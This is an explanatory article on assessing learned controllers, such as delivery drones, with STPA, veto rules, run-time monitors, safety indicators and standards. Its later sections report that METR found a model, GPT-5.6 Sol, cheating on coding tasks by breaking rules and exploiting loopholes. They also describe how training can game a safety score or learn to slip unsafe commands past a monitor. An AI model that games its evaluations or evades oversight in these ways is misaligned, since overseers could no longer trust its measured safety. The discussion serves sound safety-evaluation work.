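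Other teams attach STPA results to fault trees. Chaal and colleagues describe one such method from 2020, the Combinatorial Approach for Safety Analysis, which joins STPA to fault trees and event trees in ten steps. (An event tree starts from a failure and follows what could happen next.) The nuclear industry has reason to prefer this approach because its plants already have large fault trees. HAZCADS, a method from the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, combines STPA with fault trees for digital equipment in nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory's RESHA adds software failures found with STPA to a fault tree of redundant digital equipment. Analysts can then look for a single software fault that would disable several channels.

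Nuclear analysts often quantify shared causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If two thrusters each fail on one flight in 1,000, a beta of 0.1 means both fail on about one flight in 10,000. Beta for software faults is close to 1 when both units run identical deterministic software on identical inputs, as on the Ariane 5.

### Adding a learned controller

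None of the ship controllers described above is learned. Johansen and Utne's controller compares options using a risk model and costs, the 2023 optimiser uses equations for the ship's motion, and remote pilotage relies on people. The ship in the 2020 framework has computer vision among its sensors, which may well involve a neural network, but the risk model includes it only as reliability ratings of low, medium or high. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) combines STPA with an analysis of failures inside individual software modules to build a Bayesian network for autonomous navigation software. It concludes that the industry needs a better understanding of risks specific to AI, and risk assessment methods designed for them.

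Tests of a learned controller can fill in part of a network directly. The delivery drone's failure rates at five wind speeds already form a conditional probability table with wind as the only parent. But the table grows quickly with more parents. Adding three levels of visibility and three tree densities gives 45 combinations, which would take 900 flights to test at 20 flights per combination. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 for every combination would take nearly 135,000 flights without a failure, and retraining the drone would make the whole table out of date.

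The network's arrows need as much care as its probability tables. The network in Utne and colleagues' paper has separate input nodes for the reliability of detecting, tracking and classifying obstacles. If one neural network did all three jobs, an unfamiliar kind of boat could make all three fail at once, and unconnected nodes would understate the risk. Analysts could replace the three nodes with a single node for how familiar the scene is, or test the three functions on the same scenes and record which failures occur together.

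A joint test would also work for the ship, with the main system and the backup run through the same 1,000 simulated encounters in fog to count how often both fail. If fog blinds the backup, there should be about six double failures, and the chance of seeing none is 0.3 per cent. If the failures are independent, there would most likely be none. The test could expose the shared cause even if no analyst had drawn the arrow, as long as someone had thought to include fog.

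## Deciding on release and keeping the assessment current

Someone has to decide whether to release the system, using the joint test of the controller and its backup along with all the other results. If they combine the results into a weighted sum, good results can offset a broken safety constraint, as with any composite score.

### A passing total with a failed constraint

Take an invented drone with three results, each the share of test flights on which it did what it should. It kept its distance from obstacles on 60 per cent of flights, reached its target on all of them and recovered from every gust. The team weights separation at 0.5, reaching the target at 0.3 and recovery at 0.2, and will release any drone with a total of at least 0.75:

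$$S = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.80$$

The drone passes, although it flew too close to something on four flights in ten, because its two perfect scores make up for the low separation score. It would pass even if it broke the separation limit on half its flights. If the team had also set a threshold of 0.95 for each result (too lax for real use, but easy to calculate with), the separation score would have fallen far below it.

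A stricter limit on the total does not solve the problem, as two more invented drones show:

| Drone | Separation | Target | Recovery | Weighted total | Lowest score | Meets every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | No |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| C | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | No |

Any limit low enough to admit drone B also admits drone C. Changing the weights only changes which poor result can still pass. If the team raises the weight on separation to 0.9 and gives the other two 0.05 each, a drone with perfect separation that always reaches its target scores 0.95 even if it never recovers from a gust.

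A net figure for a whole fleet has the same weakness, since fewer deaths among passengers could hide more deaths among pedestrians. Philip Koopman and William Widen discuss how safe is safe enough for automated vehicles in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), they consider law, ethics and equity as well as risk metrics.

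### Vetoes, lowest scores and plain tables

The simplest remedy is to release the controller only if the result for every safety constraint meets its own threshold. The threshold should apply to the pessimistic end of each estimate, for the reasons shown by the drone tests in wind.

Each added veto makes a good controller less likely to be released, but doesn't help a bad one get released. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a controller that breaks the constraint and a 92 per cent chance of passing one that meets it. A controller that breaks one constraint has at most a 5 per cent chance of release, because it has to pass the test for that constraint. But a good controller facing 20 such tests has only a 19 per cent chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. A team should therefore budget for enough runs of each test and reserve vetoes for real safety constraints,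 which probably don't include delivering parcels on time.

Taking the lowest score also keeps good scores from offsetting bad ones, and it shows how bad the worst result is. It works only if the scores are comparable. Suppose separation needs 0.999 and reaching the target needs 0.90, and a drone gets 0.97 and 0.92. The lowest score is 0.92, which meets the target requirement, so the separation failure does not show. The team can make the scores comparable by dividing each observed failure rate by the tolerated one. Separation then gets 0.03/0.001 = 30 and the target gets 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. The team reports the highest ratio and releases the drone only if it is no more than 1. This applies the veto rule and also measures how badly the drone failed.

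A table with no total keeps the most information, including the number of runs and the test conditions behind each result. But the table alone doesn't determine whether to release the system, and a manager with a deadline can look at drone A's two perfect scores and weight the results in his head. It is probably best to report the table and apply the vetoes, with the rule written down before the tests begin.

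A weighted total is still useful for comparing drones that have passed every veto. If one is quieter and another flies further on a charge, the customer may reasonably trade noise against range. Developers can also use a total to choose between training runs, as long as they don't assume that the best-scoring controller is safe.

### Four checkpoints

The veto rule applies at a particular moment, and a learned controller needs several such moments. A workable schedule for the drone might look like this:

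| Checkpoint | What the team measures | Who decides | What a failed threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Match between the simulator and the operating envelope; whether the reward favours safe flights | System safety engineer, with the future operator | Training does not start until the team corrects the simulator or reward |
| Before release | Every safety constraint, in conditions kept out of training; the network and its monitor together | A board outside the development team, plus the regulator where the law requires | No release, or a narrower envelope and fresh tests inside it |
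| After each retraining | All the release tests again, on the new version | The same board | The old version stays in service if its own results still hold |
| During operation | Near misses, overrides by the monitor, and the assumptions behind the analysis | Operations manager with authority to ground the fleet | Lower speed, a smaller area or grounding, then a new look at the analysis |

Checking the reward takes minutes. Suppose a flight earns 100 points for arriving, loses 1 point per second and loses at most 5 for passing too close to a tree. A drone that saves ten seconds by brushing past the tree scores at least 5 points more than one that keeps its distance. An engineer can find this by scoring two made-up flights, before the network trains for millions of time steps and learns to brush past trees.

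If the team narrows the envelope after a failed release test, it needs new flights in the narrower range, because with enough conditions to choose from, some will look good by chance.

The people who decide on release need as much thought as the measurements. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) applies STPA to the way NASA approved technical decisions in the Space Shuttle programme. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, and one constraint on it was that cost and schedule must not influence technical decisions about safety. Leveson lists three ways the official who grants exceptions to technical requirements could cause harm, all of which had contributed to the loss of Columbia. The official could approve an unsafe exception, approve designs without checking them until exceptions become routine, or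 take so long that engineers start to work around the process.

The release decision for a learned controller is itself a control action, so a team can put the board that makes it in the control structure and look for the board's unsafe control actions (UCAs). A team that retrains weekly but has a board that meets monthly has already created one, because the board's decisions come too late.

Leveson's account of the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, shows the danger of changing a safety threshold to suit operating conditions. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, which had to stay cool. When the refrigeration unit went out of use, probably to save money, someone raised the alarm temperature to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the company didn't make sure they were repaired. A checkpoint therefore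 needs a named person who must act on a failure, and nobody should be able to change a threshold without a written reason and the board's consent.

### Monitoring the assumptions

The condition that made the controller safe may have been false for months before a near miss occurs. Leveson's leading indicators are warning signs that an assumption behind the safety design has failed or is weakening. Engineers assume that their original models were right, that people will build and operate the system as planned, and that later changes won't make either assumption false. For each indicator, they record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false.

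For the drone, one assumption might be that the wind stays below the highest tested speed. The operator checks a wind gauge before every take-off and during the flight, and lands the drone if the reading is too high. Leveson calls such a prepared response a hedging action. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, for instance by scheduling flights in the early morning, when the wind is usually light. She also uses signposts, which are foreseeable changes that trigger a new analysis. Examples are a new forest, a new sensor and a retrained network.

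Many of these checks need no statistics. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS, an on-board system, warns pilots of a collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers had assumed that pilots would follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with the ground controller's, but nobody had checked whether pilots did. The designers also relied on the airline to train its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict. The airline hadn't given that training for a long time, which a phone call could have revealed. The control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had been operating with fewer at night.

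A team needs to know which assumption each metric tests, and collecting more metrics does not replace that knowledge. Leveson reports that the Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to monitor by vulnerability, asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. She does this because likelihood estimates have a poor record. Boeing estimated that the 787 would have one battery problem in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the estimated rate. Leveson accepts that plausibility is a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that a yes-or-no judgment leaves less room for error than a numerical estimate.

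With a neural network, however, almost any assumption about the training data could plausibly fail, so the question will not shorten the list much. Leveson ranks the remaining assumptions by the severity of the hazards they could lead to. A team with test data can go further and schedule the most frequent checks for the assumptions whose failure did the most damage in simulation. The *STPA Handbook* has a chapter on leading indicators, and a presentation from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) reduces the procedure to four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan the actions to take.

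### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires something similar but attaches a threshold to each indicator. The standard is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL calls the standard's approach claim-based and says it prescribes topics the safety case must address.

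*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the indicators fit into that argument. A safety performance indicator (SPI) compares a measured value with a threshold and belongs to one claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The claim can also be false when the value has not crossed the threshold, as when the drone's LiDAR misses a branch. An SPI can therefore justify withdrawing permission to fly, but the drone is not proven safe just because no SPI has crossed its threshold.

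A team using STPA can treat its safety constraints as claims and attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to them. Some SPIs will be lagging, such as a count of collisions, and others leading, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires the team to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them, which prevents the team from pooling results across retrained versions. When the team assesses a software update, the standard requires it to consider new SPIs.

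When an SPI fails, the response depends on how much the risk has risen. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from larger safety margins, such as a lower speed, through geofences, which restrict where the vehicles may go, to grounding the whole fleet. Developers may also have to change the software or the training data.

How quickly the operator can respond depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose 500 drones make ten flights a day each, and an update raises the rate of separation breaches, in which a drone flies too close to something, from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 100. The problem is obvious by the first evening, but only after about 50 breaches instead of the usual five. If only ten drones get the update, the operator will see about seven breaches in the first week instead of fewer than one. That takes longer to notice but exposes far fewer people, so a gradual rollout seems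 better for a retrained controller.

Ratiu and colleagues call their argument initial work and list ways it could fail. The leading indicators may not give enough warning, and some claims will have no indicator because a safety case contains so many. They suggest watching for cases where a loss occurs, or a high-level claim fails, without prior warning from any lower-level SPI.

### A monitor that overrides the network

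Run-time assurance works within a single flight, whereas an operator who slows the fleet after a day of bad results acts too late for the flights already in the air. A simpler component that engineers have verified checks each command and replaces any that would break a safety limit. Unlike the ship controllers that weigh a calculated risk against cost, this component enforces its limits regardless of cost or any other consideration.

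Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, carried out what they describe as the first STPA of such a combination. They analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The monitor has to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. It picks the permitted command closest to the one that the network wanted:

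$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the network's command, and each $BC_i$ is a condition that keeps the aircraft within one of its limits. If the network's command meets every condition, it goes through unchanged.

The monitor can't wait until the aircraft reaches a limit. A wingman at exactly the minimum distance may be closing too fast to avoid a collision. In a simplified case with a minimum distance $d_{\min}$, closing speed $v$ and greatest possible deceleration $a$, the monitor has to act while the distance is still at least:

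$$d = d_{\min} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With invented values of 100 metres, 20 metres per second and 2 metres per second squared, that distance is 200 metres. A delay of half a second in the position data adds another 10 metres. If the engineers add too much margin, the monitor will keep overriding harmless commands and the wingman may never join the formation.

This monitor has two backups. An envelope protection monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if, for example, the speed or the angle of the wing to the airflow goes out of range. The pilot can also take over at any time. If the collision monitor develops a fault, it must alert the pilot and send an error signal that switches control automatically.

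These layers are not fully independent, because in the control structure drawn by Hobbs and colleagues, the network, both monitors and the pilot all receive the same position reports. If the report of the lead aircraft's position is wrong, the network may steer towards that aircraft and the collision monitor may not detect the danger. The pilot's eyesight is then the main independent check. Under one of the study's "soft" constraints, the wingman should stay no higher than the lead when they are close, so that the pilot can keep the lead in sight. The pilot has to know that the monitor doesn't enforce soft constraints, because breaking this one could remove the best protection against a false position report.

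### What the score then has to cover

Once a monitor can override the network, the network's own failure rate no longer determines whether a constraint holds. The team has to assess the pair. Let $U$ be an unsafe command from the network, $M$ a miss by the monitor and $F$ an unnecessary override. If every missed command leads to a breach, the chance of a breach on a flight is roughly:

$$P(\text{breach}) = P(U)\,P(M \mid U) + P(\text{no } U)\,P(F \mid \text{no } U)\,P(\text{breach} \mid F)$$

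Suppose the network gives an unsafe command on 1 flight in 100 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those. The first term is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor also intervenes needlessly on 5 per cent of the other flights, and 1 in 1,000 of those interventions causes a breach, the total rises to about 1 in 6,700. If a tenth of the unsafe commands come from false position reports that also cause the monitor to miss them, the first term alone rises to about 11 in 10,000.

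Adding a monitor would not make drone A acceptable for release either. The drone breaks the separation limit on 40 per cent of flights, so a monitor that misses 1 in 100 breaches would still let one through on 4 flights in 1,000.

Hobbs and colleagues report no measured rates because the flight test was hypothetical. They say the designers should decide what rates of missed detections and false alarms are acceptable, how often the monitor must run, and how much noise and delay it must tolerate. Each of these needs its own threshold, as does the time a person or backup takes to regain control after a handover.

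To measure misses faster, some tests in the study's plan replace the network with a scripted controller that can deliberately fly towards the limits. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 unsafe command in 100, a tester needs 299 unsafe commands without a miss. A good network might take 30,000 flights to produce that many, whereas a script can produce one on every flight. But the script may not reproduce the network's odder mistakes, so the team still has to test the monitor with the real network, and again after retraining, because a new network may make mistakes that the monitor handles less well.

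When the monitor correctly overrides a command in operation, that command was unsafe but did no harm. A rising override rate is therefore one of the best leading indicators available, and the monitor produces it automatically.

### What the standards ask for

Standards for learned components now call for this general kind of evidence, but they mostly leave the method to the developer. The most specific document for the car industry is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles and describes properties that a developer can use to argue that the vehicle has no unreasonable risk. The summary of the ISO draft also mentions data quality, measures to control failures, testing and the evidence needed to support the argument. The published scope does not mention STPA or a safety score. The 2024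 edition is still the published one, but ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, so a team should check for a new edition before relying on a clause.

ISO 21448 deals with cars that behave unsafely although nothing has broken, for instance because their sensors can't cope with the conditions. STPA suits that problem well, and engineers at the Chinese carmaker BYD use it for work under this standard and ISO 26262, which covers failures. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rates each UCA by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well people could control the outcome. The ratings narrow down which UCAs go on to causal analysis, so this method can also drop a UCA before anyone has looked for its causes. The study looks at conventional functions such as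 braking and steering. It shows that a carmaker can fit STPA into this work, but not that ISO 21448 endorses it. The ratings set priorities but don't measure the car's safety.

Europe's aviation rules for AI are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its AI guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or share work with them. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. On 3 June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 3 for ten weeks of consultation. EASA says it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. A controller like the delivery drone's would depend on both additions, which are still proposals.

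EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. Its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers topics including the operational domain and risk assessment, according to a flight-school training head quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

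EASA (2026) summarised what it expects in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The evidence should show that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Authorities should ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data after deployment. The amount of evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. The paper does not mention STPA or any score, and it gives no numerical threshold.

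A developer who wants to use STPA with measured thresholds will therefore have to persuade the authority that the thresholds are adequate. STPA makes it easy to answer one of EASA's questions, how the evidence links to the safety assessment, because each test traces back to a loss. The choice of thresholds is harder to defend after the results are in. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants, which would be a good time to agree on the thresholds and the veto rule.

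## Checking whether a score can be trusted

An authority that agreed to the thresholds in advance still has to decide whether to trust the developer's score. A reviewer can run five checks, which work best in this order because an early failure makes the later results meaningless. For example, if nobody listed a hazard, changing the weights won't make the score account for it.

| Check | How to run it | What failure looks like |
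|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A second team searches for hazards without seeing the first team's list | The second team finds serious hazards that the score leaves out |
| Repeatability | Two teams calculate the score separately for the same design | They reach different release decisions |
| Sensitivity | Recalculate with other defensible weights and counting rules | The decision changes |
| Training | Compare the score with a measurement that developers never used in training | The score rises from version to version but the other measurement doesn't |
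| Prediction | Compare scores fixed in advance with later near misses | Systems with good scores have as many near misses as systems with bad ones |

### Is anything missing from the list?

A hazard that nobody listed counts as zero risk in the score. Suppose a drone has 20 listed unsafe control actions (UCAs), each of which occurs on 1 flight in 10,000. Together they affect at most 1 flight in 500. If the analysts overlooked a UCA that occurs on 1 flight in 100, the true figure could be about 1 in 83, which is six times as high. Testing the 20 listed UCAs would not reveal the missing one.

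There is some evidence that STPA finds more than older methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared it with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train's door controller, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision warning system TCAS. The groups rotated, so every technique covered every system once. For each task, the students had two hours of training and two hours to write software safety requirements, which their group then merged into one list.

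| Technique | Average recall | Average coverage of types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

Recall here is the number of requirements a technique produced, divided by the number that all three produced. The three averages add up to exactly 1. If two techniques had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once, the total would be above 1. So either the techniques never found the same requirement, or "recall" is each technique's share of all the requirements the students wrote down, including duplicates. The first is hard to believe for three analyses of the same train door. On the second reading, STPA produced 92 per cent more requirements than fault trees in 32 per cent more time. Recall calculated this way doesn't measure how many requirements all three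 techniques missed.

Coverage is more useful to someone building a score. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output. On average, STPA found 70 per cent of the types that the three techniques found between them. The older techniques found the rest, which a score built on STPA alone would have left out. The differences in recall were statistically significant, but there were only three group lists per technique, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The experiment gives some reason to base a score on STPA, but it more strongly supports running a second method alongside it.

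Two independent searches also give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose one team finds $n_1 = 40$ UCAs and another finds $n_2 = 30$, with $m = 24$ on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the UCAs there are, the total is:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

The two lists together contain 46 UCAs, so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate for UCAs is probably too low, because a UCA that one team finds hard to imagine is usually hard for the other team too. A low estimate of missing UCAs is therefore only weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete, although a high estimate is a clear warning that they are not.

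### Exit criteria for loss scenarios

John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, has developed a stricter version of STPA's fourth step. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the loss scenarios for each UCA into four classes. For a drone that fails to swerve, they would be:

1. The LiDAR shows the tree correctly, but the network gives no command to swerve.
2. The tree is there, but the LiDAR doesn't show it adequately.
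3. The network commands a swerve, but the motors don't receive the command.
4. The motors receive the command, but the drone doesn't swerve.

In each class, analysts must look for causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. This gives a reviewer eight items to check for each UCA, or 240 for a drone with 30 UCAs. Thomas lists these clear exit criteria among the method's advantages. The method also has a stopping rule for analysts working on the network's own decision, who stop at the edge of the controller after identifying the inputs that would trigger the UCA. The sources of those inputs belong under feedback.

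Thomas applies the method to the Mars Polar Lander. Why might the controller shut down the engines even though the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air? Asking this leads to a requirement that the real software lacked, that it must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. (Thomas knew the answer in advance, of course.)

When the controller is a neural network, its own decision is the hardest part to analyse. Thomas suggests going through the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model and so on, but the delivery drone's network has no readable version of most of these. A team could write "poor generalisation" in the box and meet the exit criteria without learning anything. The criteria also start from the list of UCAs, so they can't reveal a missing UCA or hazard.

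Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, reports eight years of testing the method on projects ranging from nuclear power to software at Google, and says it found previously overlooked scenarios every time. These results are encouraging, but almost any second search finds things that the first one missed, so a fair test would give another team the same number of hours with the old procedure. Thomas says the method has more rules and takes longer to teach and learn, but that it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer. On one real project, experts on the system needed less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for a class of scenario.

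### Would another team get the same score?

Thomas also says that his method makes the result depend less on the analyst. Ordinary STPA results seem to depend on the analyst a good deal. Salmon and colleagues, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, list a lack of evidence on reliability and validity as a long-standing problem of methods that analyse people and technology as one system. The limited testing of STPA suggests weak to moderate reliability, even when the same analyst repeats an analysis.

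Teams that disagree about the list of UCAs can give the same drone different scores. Suppose the two teams with 40 and 30 UCAs each score it by the share of UCAs on their own list that pass their tests. On the first team's list, 36 of 40 pass, so the drone scores 90 per cent. On the second team's list, 21 of 30 pass, so it scores 70 per cent. The second team thought of six UCAs that the first team missed, and the drone fails the tests for all six. On the combined list, 36 of 46 pass, or 78 per cent.

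Pooling the lists seems to be the best remedy. Dallat and Salmon evaluated a related method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* and found that individual participants did poorly, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts who re-examined the participants' "false alarms" concluded that these might be credible risks. A reviewer should therefore not dismiss an unfamiliar hazard just because it isn't on the official list. For a safety score, the simplest rule is to keep every hazard that any team found until someone gives a written reason for removing it.

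In a 2023 thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, Sadeghi found that researchers seldom validate their hazard analyses and that practitioners have little guidance on how to do it. The thesis proposes a framework of 15 tests of whether an STPA is comprehensive, accurate and credible. STPA experts whom Sadeghi interviewed liked having clear guidance for each step. But interviews can't show whether an analysis that passes the tests misses fewer hazards, and Sadeghi says the framework still needs testing in practice. It should make a useful checklist, but the number of tests passed shouldn't be used as another score.

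### Lists written by language models

A language model can produce a second list with little effort. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of the aircraft brakes and asked it for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the UCAs correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of the scenarios correct and useful, and none incorrect.

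The result for the scenarios is better evidence about the judging than about the model. The analysis was of an aircraft's brakes, but the prompt included hazards that the handbook takes from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios trace to these. The judges rated all 22 correct and useful, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that a link to such a hazard doesn't make a scenario invalid. But a team that wanted scenarios about its own aircraft would be left with 27 of the 50.

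The five scenarios printed in the paper also lack depth. Each just adds a malfunction as the cause of a hazard from the list, such as a structural failure of the wing that leads to a loss of airframe integrity. None mentions a command or describes an accident in which nothing failed.

Wrong links between findings can distort severity ratings. In one generated UCA, the brake computer does not engage Autobrake "when required", which gives no specific context. The model linked this UCA to aircraft flying too close together in the air, which looks wrong. In a separate test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses, the model found every link in the handbook but also added others. For a radiation therapy machine, half the links it proposed were not in the handbook, although the handbook should have included at least one of them. If severity follows the worst linked loss, extra links can raise it but never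 lower it, so they are a safer error than missing links.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues generated each list once, so their study doesn't show whether a second run would produce the same UCAs. They also acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook in training. According to their summary of earlier work, two studies found that about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct, and Qi and others found ChatGPT's results unreliable without human intervention. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but the share of correct UCAs doesn't measure how many the model left out. A team can use a language model to add to its list, ideally over several runs, but should not treat the model's agreement with the list as evidence that the list is complete.

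### Does the decision survive other counting rules?

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the method. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated, by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. R&D World reports how much the estimate depended on the way METR counted those attempts:

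| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it removes data on several of the longest tasks, which is probably why the interval is so wide.

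A reviewer mainly needs to know whether the decision depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a company's safeguards work for tasks of up to 40 hours, so it may deploy only models with a shorter time horizon. Sol qualifies under METR's usual rule but fails under the other two, so the measurement can't support a release. If the limit were 8 hours, Sol would fail under all three rules, and the company could refuse to release it without deciding how to count cheating.

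Evaluators should also count cheating separately. When a controller breaks the rules of its task, that may be an unsafe control action (UCA). If a score counts cheating only as failure to complete the task, a model that cheats more will appear less capable, and therefore safer if the safety test is a limit on capability.

The reviewer should also ask who controlled the published result. METR's post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation.

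For a weighted score, the equivalent test is to find the weight at which the decision flips. Suppose two drones have passed every veto, and a customer is choosing between them on quietness and range. One scores 0.90 for quietness and 0.60 for range, and the other scores 0.70 and 0.85. With a weight of $w$ on quietness, the totals are equal when:

$$0.90w + 0.60(1-w) = 0.70w + 0.85(1-w)$$

This gives $w \approx 0.56$. A customer with a weight of 0.6 would buy the quieter drone, and one with a weight of 0.5 would buy the drone with the longer range. Hardly anyone could defend 0.6 against 0.5, so the score doesn't settle which drone to buy. It would if the choice flipped at 0.95. This test is more informative than adding random noise of a fixed size, as the air-taxi team did, because it shows how far a judgement would have to move to change the outcome.

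### Training against the score

A score that passes these checks can still stop working when developers train the controller to raise it. Write the score as true safety plus an error:

$$S(\theta) = T(\theta) + E(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $T$ for how safe the controller really is and $E$ for the error in measuring it. Training changes $\theta$ in whatever direction raises $S$, whether the increase comes from $T$ or from $E$. Early gains are probably mostly in $T$, because an untrained drone makes so many mistakes. Once training has removed those, exploiting the measurement error may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

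The delivery drone's LiDAR-based penalty should deduct 1 point when the drone's true distance from a tree is 0.20 metres. If the shorter path past the tree saves time worth half a point, cutting the corner loses the drone half a point overall, so it learns to keep its distance. But if a sharp tilt turns the laser away from the trunk, so that the LiDAR records 0.60 metres and the penalty disappears, cutting the corner with a tilt gains half a point. Training will then favour the tilt, and the recorded clearance will improve while the true clearance gets worse.

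The monitor's override rate has the same weakness. If developers add it to the reward, the rate may fall because the network learns to give fewer unsafe commands, or because it learns to give them where the monitor doesn't detect them.

Keeping some test conditions out of retraining catches only part of this problem, because the drone would tilt in an unfamiliar forest too. The reviewer needs a different measurement that no developer has used to adjust or select a network, such as the true clearance calculated by the simulator. If the recorded clearance rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres over several versions while the true clearance falls from 0.3 to 0.2 metres, the score has failed. Sol's cheating is the sort of behaviour one would expect from a model trained on automatically graded tasks, though METR's measurement doesn't show what caused it.

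A manager under pressure to raise the share of UCAs that pass can do so by merging the ones that fail. On the combined list of 46, merging the ten failures into one raises the share from 78 per cent (36 of 46) to 97 per cent (36 of 37), with no change to the drone. A reviewer should compare each list with the previous one and ask why each missing entry was dropped.

### Does the score predict incidents?

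A score could pass all these checks and still have little to do with what later goes wrong. The evidence for the STPA-based scores in earlier sections includes no comparison with later incidents, so it is not known whether the scores predict them. STPA may not be unusual in this, since Salmon and colleagues see a field-wide shortage of methods that can predict behaviour.

A drone operator could run a study to find out. It would need many combinations of network version and route, because 500 drones that run the same network through the same forest would all have the same score. The study could go like this:

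1. Analysts score every combination, and someone outside the project keeps the scores secret.
2. The operator flies the combinations that have passed every veto, without knowing their scores.
3. Independent instruments record the number of flights and every separation breach.
4. People who don't know the scores work out the cause of each breach and check whether it was on the STPA list.
5. A statistician tests how well the scores predicted the breaches, and how well a simple alternative did, such as the average wind speed on the route.

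Keeping the score secret from the operator matters because an operator who sees a poor score will slow the drones down. This prevents the breaches, so a score that predicts breaches well looks useless. Comparing the score with a simple alternative also matters because, if wind speed predicts breaches just as well, the operator could use a wind gauge instead.

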